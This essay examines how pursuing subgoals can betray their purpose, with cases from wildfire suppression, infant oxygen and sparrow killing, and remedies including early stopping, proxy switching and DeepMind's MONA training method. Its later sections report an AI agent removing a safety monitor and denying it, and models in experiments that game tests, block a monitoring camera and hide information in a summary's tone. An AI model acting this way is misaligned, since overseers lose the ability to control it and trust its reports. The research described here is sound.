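In 1935 the United States Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should control every fire by ten o'clock the morning after someone reported it. The parent goal was to protect forests and the people near them, and the subgoal was to put out each fire, which crews got very good at. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* reports that suppression in the United States and Canada reduced the number of fires and the area burned in some fire-prone regions.

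Some foresters objected early. Elers Koch argued in 1935 that fighting fires in remote mountains was a waste of effort, and in 1943 Harold Weaver warned that without regular fires, ponderosa pine forests were filling with dense young trees. The Forest Service dropped the rule in the 1970s, but crews still put out most fires quickly.

The usual explanation for the harm done by fire suppression is that unburned wood and brush fuel later fires. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) describe a second, immediate effect in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. Crews can put out mild fires much more easily than fierce ones, so the fires that remain are mostly fierce.

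Suppose 90 mild fires would each burn 10 hectares, 10% of it severely, and 10 fierce fires would each burn 100 hectares, 60% of it severely. Without firefighters, 1,900 hectares burn, 690 of them (36%) severely. If crews put out all the mild fires and half of the fierce ones, only 500 hectares burn, but 300 of them (60%) burn severely. The remaining fires are more severe on average, although less forest burns severely overall.

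Kreider and colleagues simulated thousands of fires under identical conditions, changing only how hard crews fought them. With maximum suppression, crews kept 97% to 99% of fires below 121 hectares in all but the most extreme conditions. This is almost complete success on a local test that counts contained fires. But the largest 1% of fires then accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. On average, more than twice as large a share of each fire burned severely. Average severity rose by as much as it did under 102 years of simulated climate change.

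Suppression also made the burned area grow faster as the climate became drier, doubling every 14 years instead of every 39 years without suppression. The total area burned was still smaller with suppression, so whether the policy did harm overall depends on how much worse a severe fire is than a mild one, and on what the extra mild fires would have done to forests and towns.

Simulation can't determine how much of today's fire problem comes from past suppression. Hardly any landscapes without suppression exist for comparison, and long-term monitoring is rare. Weather also has a large effect. According to *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, changes in the dryness of the air account for 56% of the variation in burned area across the western United States from 1984 to 2020. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, a 2026 study, finds no link in sequoia groves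 between the time since the last fire and the share of severe fire. This is evidence against the explanation based on fuel, at least in those groves, but not against the one based on which fires escape suppression.

### Which link broke

In all six cases people mostly achieved the subgoal. Babies got the oxygen, sparrows disappeared and crews put out fires. But achieving the subgoals didn't achieve the parent goals, so a more accurate count of dead sparrows or contained fires wouldn't have helped. These are mostly cases of honest drift. The main exception is the exaggerated harvest reports in China, which hid the failure rather than causing it.

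| Measure | Subgoal reached | What happened to the parent goal | Time until the problem was recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling boys | A friendship with an adult | No less crime, perhaps more | 39 years |
| Extra oxygen | Plenty of oxygen | Blindness | About 12 years |
| Restricted oxygen | Less blindness | Probably more deaths | More than 5 years |
| Avoiding peanuts | No peanuts in infancy | More allergy among high-risk children | 17 years |
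| Killing sparrows | Fewer sparrows | Smaller harvests | 2 years |
| Planting only spruce | A large, uniform first crop | Weaker later crops in some places | About a century |
| Putting out every fire | Fewer and smaller fires | More severe fires among those that escape | About 40 years |

The link between subgoal and goal broke in different ways. Giving oxygen affected a part of the body that nobody was checking, and restricting it later affected another. Killing sparrows removed a pest that also ate other pests. The first spruce crop used up what the earlier forest had left in the soil. Fire suppression most resembles the selection effects behind Goodhart's law, because it removes the mild fires and leaves the extreme ones.

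There were warnings in at least three of the cases. Zhu's was the clearest. He named the mechanism, and someone could have tested it in a few counties within a season or two. Koch and Weaver had less direct evidence, and the damage they feared would take decades to appear. The planners of the oxygen trial themselves worried that restricting oxygen might increase deaths, and one group of doctors thought the risk unjustified. In 1957 a letter to a medical journal questioned whether the trial had shown that restriction was safe. Neither the letter nor the Johns Hopkins figures three years later had much effect.

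Patz's nurses also warned of a danger, and by acting on their warning they could have ruined the trial that helped to expose the cause of the blindness. The danger they feared was probably real for some babies, but even a real risk can be a poor reason to prevent a test.

### How far to trust such stories

The cobra bounty is the most famous story of this kind and one of the least reliable. In the usual version, officials in Delhi pay a reward for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the breeders release their snakes when the officials cancel the reward. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in a 2001 book. British officials in India did pay for dead snakes, and some suspected that people were breeding them, but nobody seems to have found a contemporary record of the whole sequence in Delhi.

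A similar story from Hanoi has much better support. The historian Michael Vann found it in French colonial archives and published it in 2003. In 1902 the authorities feared plague and wanted fewer rats in the city's new sewers. They hired rat catchers, then offered everyone a small payment for each tail. Soon officials noticed live rats without tails and discovered that people were raising rats outside the city, so they ended the payments. Gaming broke the first link here, because a tail no longer meant a dead rat. The archives show that this happened, but not how many of the tails came from such rats or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than before.

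Well-documented cases can still mislead as a group, because people collect them for how badly they ended. Imagine 1,000 measures, of which 20 do serious harm years later. Suppose critics warn about 16 of those 20, and also about 294 of the 980 that turn out fine. A book about the 20 failures would correctly report that people ignored warnings in 80% of them. But of the 310 measures that critics warned about, only 16, or about 5%, did serious harm. A collection of disasters can't show how often measures go wrong or how much a warning should count. It also leaves out measures that someone stopped in time.

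Hindsight also makes harm look easier to predict than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people thought that ending had been more likely than the others did, even when they were asked to ignore what they knew. Anyone who reads about the sparrows today knows about the famine, but Mao's officials had to weigh farmers' complaints about stolen grain against the biologist Zhu's objection. That doesn't excuse them for refusing to investigate, since Zhu had asked only for more research.

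Zhu's argument relied partly on a story about Frederick the Great, which also describes a well-meant measure that did harm later. The story was useful because it drew attention to what sparrows eat, which could be checked. It couldn't have shown by itself that the same harm would occur in China.

Some measures that people feared have turned out well. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation, partly because it doubted that the method was safe. Critics feared that the children would have serious abnormalities. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in 1978, and more than ten million have followed. Most are healthy. They are more likely than other children to be born early, partly because doctors used to implant several embryos at once, which often led to twins or triplets. The oldest is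 only 48, so their health in old age is still unknown.

Genetic engineering caused even wider alarm. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. They agreed on safety rules the next year, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work for several months. No known epidemic has come from such an experiment, and since 1982 modified bacteria have produced human insulin for people with diabetes. But the research was done under safety rules, so we can't tell from this record what would have happened without them.

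## Ways to keep subgoals tied to their purpose

People who have to rely on an imperfect subgoal can pursue it less aggressively, replace it when it stops working, explain what it is for, or check it against measures that no one is rewarded for improving. Each method has drawbacks, and most help with only one of the two links between a test and the parent goal.

### Stopping early

If a proxy and the true goal rise together at first, people can avoid harm by stopping before the two diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically where the divergence occurs and derives a rule for when to stop.

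A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies work like coordinates, so every policy is a point in a space, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The error in a proxy is then the angle between its direction and the true reward's direction.

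A walker in a fenced field shows the idea in two dimensions. The walker wants to get as far as possible in a direction 40° north of east (the true reward), but a faulty compass leads them to maximise their distance due east (the proxy). Each metre they walk east still takes them 0.77 metres in the direction they want (cos 40°). Then they reach a fence that runs 60° south of east. If they follow it to get further east, each metre adds half a metre to the proxy but takes 0.17 metres off the true reward.

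If the angle is less than 90°, the true reward is certain to rise until the policy reaches its first boundary. After that, the true reward may rise or fall. Each new boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a fall grows with more optimisation.

The walker doesn't know which way the compass is wrong, only that the error is at most some angle θ. Following a fence is safe if the fence's angle from due east and θ add up to less than 90°, because the right direction then can't lie behind them. This leads to the stopping rule. Stop as soon as

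(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the proxy's steepest possible gain)

With a θ of 40°, the walker stops when a metre of walking brings them less than 0.64 metres further east. A metre along the fence brings them only 0.5 metres further east, so they stop there.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward can't fall before this point if θ is an upper limit on the error. They tested the rule on small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it.

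However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In about four fifths of the experiments there was no fall to prevent, so the rule could only reduce the reward. In the walker's case, if the right direction had been 40° south of east, following the fence would have gained 0.94 metres per metre. The walker loses that gain because the rule guards against the worst direction the error allows.

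The rule also needs a value for θ. If people set it too low, the result can be as bad as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive but trusted source, such as expert judgement. Maier and colleagues think nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so they would instead stop with a safety margin, or limit a model's capacity to keep it from optimising beyond a certain point. But choosing the size of the margin takes a guess much like the one about θ.

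Early stopping limits the strain on both links but doesn't strengthen either, so it is most useful where a worse outcome would be disastrous and a smaller gain is acceptable.

### Changing the proxy

Instead of stopping for good, people can switch to another proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who modelled the recommendation website, propose switching so that the proxy always covers the most and the least sensitive features, while the other features stay constant. A feature's sensitivity is the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. Resources then move from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and under certain conditions this leads to the best possible state.

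Suppose the website scores 8 for revenue, 4 for engagement quality, 4 for content diversity and 2 for community well-being. The total is 18, and the squares add up to the limit of 100. Raising a high score takes more resources than raising a low one, so revenue is the least sensitive feature and well-being the most. The first proxy is the sum of those two. Maximising it brings both to about 5.8 and the total to 19.7. In two more rounds, the designers pair each of these features with one that is still at 4. All four then reach 5, and the total is 20, the highest possible. (This version is simplified, because it finishes each round before choosing the next proxy.)

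Neth replies that the scheme requires measuring what people couldn't measure in the first place. The first round needs a score for well-being, which the designers had left out because it was so hard to measure. They also have to measure the true value to calculate sensitivities, and hold the other features constant, including any they can't observe. If they could do all this, they would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once is easier, but a feature that nobody can measure will be missing from all of them.

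Neth also describes a weaker rule that requires only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. People push the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This may not lead to the best possible state, but it can come close. In the example with happiness and beauty, starting from 3 of each, people would stop at a total of about 6.58, compared with a best possible total of 6.64.

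But people have to notice quickly when the total falls. Suppose happiness rises by 0.1 a month and news of the total arrives six months late. By the time people stop, the total has fallen to about 5.0, below the 6 they started with. The total can also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, so people may drop a proxy that was helping. Institutions may have legal reasons to keep pursuing a proxy even when the total falls. With an AI system, the rule assumes that the system lets people switch it off. Neth thinks this is not guaranteed, but that ensuring it is arguably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

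A new proxy can repair the link between the subgoal and the goal, or the link between the test and the subgoal. Mao changed the subgoal when he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests, but only after two years of killing sparrows. OpenAI changed the test by moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, which had many of the same faults.

### Telling people what a task is for

Someone who knows the purpose of a task can notice when the task no longer serves it, which helps with the second link, between subgoal and parent goal. Armies have developed this idea into a doctrine called mission command, which goes back to reforms in the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it in 1806.

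Under mission command, an order gives both a task and the reason for it, such as "seize the bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by dawn". If the company given this order finds the bridge destroyed but a ford upstream, it can secure the ford instead. A company that knew only the task might capture the ruins and report success. US Army doctrine tells commanders to state the purpose of an operation and the result they want. Subordinates may then depart from the details of an order that no longer fits the situation, as long as they keep to that purpose.

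The evidence that mission command works is mostly historical. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, calculated that German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties at about a 50% higher rate than the British and American troops they fought. Admirers often attribute the difference to the German army's use of mission command. But training, experience and the advantages of defence could also explain it, and critics dispute the calculation.

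Acting on initiative has also gone badly. In the 1870 war against France, the Prussian general Karl von Steinmetz repeatedly went beyond his orders. At Gravelotte he sent troops across a ravine into heavy fire and lost thousands of men, and he was soon removed from command. An officer who departs from an order can also disrupt the plans of neighbouring units that expected him to follow it.

People may also fail to understand a stated purpose. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, gave company commanders a plan from their own battalion commander and then presented them with unexpected events. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted only about a third of the time. The study was small, but it suggests that a sentence about purpose isn't enough without a lot of shared training. Similarly, in the experiments on surrogation, discussing a strategy helped managers less than choosing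 it themselves.

### Telling AI systems what a task is for

The coding agent that sent only the first line of each warning through `LOG_WARNING` was told what to build. If it had also been told that warnings might later go to a file, it would have had a reason to send the other lines through `LOG_WARNING` too.

OpenAI now tries to convey purposes more generally through its *Model Spec*, the document that describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version had an overview of goals and trade-offs, mainly for human readers but also to give the model some context, and the rest was direct instructions. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that as models take more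 consequential actions, they need good judgement in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

The new version also adds a section on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories as evidence of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they would probably enjoy it. This is aimed at the kind of flattery that spread with the GPT-4o update.

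A model that looks beyond its instructions may guess wrong. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. For example, a model can tell a user that they will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

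This is more cautious than mission command, which lets an officer secure the ford without asking anyone. OpenAI's model should usually raise the problem and leave the choice to the user. The user can then correct a wrong guess, but checking with the user takes time and works less well for an agent that runs for hours with nobody available to answer.

A purpose also comes with unstated constraints, as the baker's errand for cocoa powder did. OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects, but Mowshowitz notes that it also moved the principle to a level that users can explicitly override, though this may change little in practice. Mowshowitz is more critical of the new examples, because many have such obvious answers that a model would learn little from them about hard cases, which matter because the five values often conflict.

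No published evidence yet shows that organising the document around values makes models behave better. OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this and plans to share results later. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

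### Rewarding steps that look sensible in advance

An agent that learns from final results can discover that an early step makes it easier to cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes the reason to take such a step.

Under MONA, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, each action earns only

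immediate reward + overseer's approval

and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards it. The approval reflects how useful an overseer expects the step to be later on. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. An early step that sets up a later cheat earns nothing extra unless the overseer happens to like it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a language model that had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. An automated judge rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. If every test expects the same answer, for example, a program that always gives that answer passes them all. Although both models received the same kind of feedback, this model earned more reward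 than the one trained with MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests not used in training.

In a second experiment, an agent in a simple grid world had to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the run when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far ahead learned to block the camera's view with one block, push the other into the hole and then push in the first, which earned the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn this cheat. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with very noisy forecasts, some planning distance still gave good results without the cheat.

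The overseer has to judge whether a step looks good, not how it turned out. A third experiment shows why. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. In this invented data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. MONA prevented this, but the model hid the nationality again when the approval came from running the decision through a fixed copy of the model and scoring the outcome.

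These experiments used small, artificial tasks that Farquhar and colleagues built to provoke cheating, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would be needed. Karwowski and colleagues provide independent support, having found that short-sighted training reduced the fall in true reward in their simulated worlds.

MONA can reduce performance because an agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. A program trained with MONA would probably never have found that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve monitoring for cheating.

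MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that checks for each expected test and returns the right answer, and a chatbot could flatter its user. Developers therefore have to keep the steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

The method mainly protects the first link, by giving the agent no reason to tamper with a later test. The second link depends on the overseer's foresight. Most doctors in the 1940s would have approved of giving premature babies extra oxygen, so a rule that rewarded steps for looking sensible would have encouraged it.

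### Measures that carry no rewards

Farquhar and colleagues could tell that the first model was cheating because they had kept some tests out of its training. The same precaution works for people. In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test that determined rewards and penalties for schools. Within two years, fourth-graders' reading scores on it rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that Kentucky's reading scores on a national test with no consequences for schools had hardly changed.

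The two tests didn't cover exactly the same material, so part of the gain may have been real learning that the national test missed. But a gap that large is a strong sign of a broken first link, and the state's own scores didn't show it. A separate measure that is closer to the parent goal can also expose a break in the second link, as the death count did in the trial of heart drugs.

Separate measures are expensive because someone has to collect them without using them to reward anybody. They also become less reliable with use. If a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the reserved tests, those tests have become a selection measure, and its score will be too high for the same reason as the top applicant's in the hiring example. The developer can avoid this by using the reserved tests only to decide whether to trust the main score and replacing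 them from time to time. Google's decision not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning follows the same principle.

### Following up for years and keeping a way back

A reserved measure may still be taken too early to show the outcome that matters. The only direct remedy is to follow some people until that outcome occurs, but the wider rollout needn't wait for the result. The school authority could introduce its new reading method widely, pick some schools at random to wait, and compare the earnings of the two groups of pupils 30 years later.

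In the earlier example, this took about 4,400 pupils per group, or 11,000 to allow for dropouts. Two groups of 11,000 would be less than 4% of the roughly 600,000 children in one school year in England. Official records can reduce the number further. Decades after Project STAR, Raj Chetty and colleagues found about 95% of its pupils in tax data, without having to keep in touch with them. Until the long-term result is available, a surrogate index can provide an estimate, which researchers can later check against that result.

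Long-term follow-up tests both links at once, but someone must act on the results to repair either one. It can fail if the comparison schools adopt the new method before the study ends, or if nobody pays for the last round of data collection. It also misses outcomes that nobody thought to record, as the oxygen trial missed babies who died on their first day.

People can act on a late answer only if they can still change the decision. Collingridge, who described the dilemma of controlling new technology, recommended choosing options that are easy to correct when they turn out badly. Suppose a measure has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 a year for 30 years and a 20% chance of doing harm of 30 a year, and people learn which after five years. The expected total is 30 × (8 − 6) = 60 if they can't undo the measure, and 5 × 2 + 25 × 8 = 210 if they can. A reversible version with half the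 benefit and the same possible harm still comes to 90, so it can be worth giving up a lot of benefit to keep a measure reversible.

Nobody has tested this preference for reversible decisions in a trial, but the cases fit it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, whereas a forester who regrets planting spruce may have to wait decades for a different forest. Reversing a decision doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Doctors cut back on oxygen within a year of the 1954 trial, but that didn't restore the sight of children whom oxygen had already blinded.

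It also has to remain possible to return to the old method. The school authority would have to keep the old textbooks in print and keep training some teachers in the old method until it knew whether the new one worked. This costs money every year, and it will look like waste if the new method turns out well.
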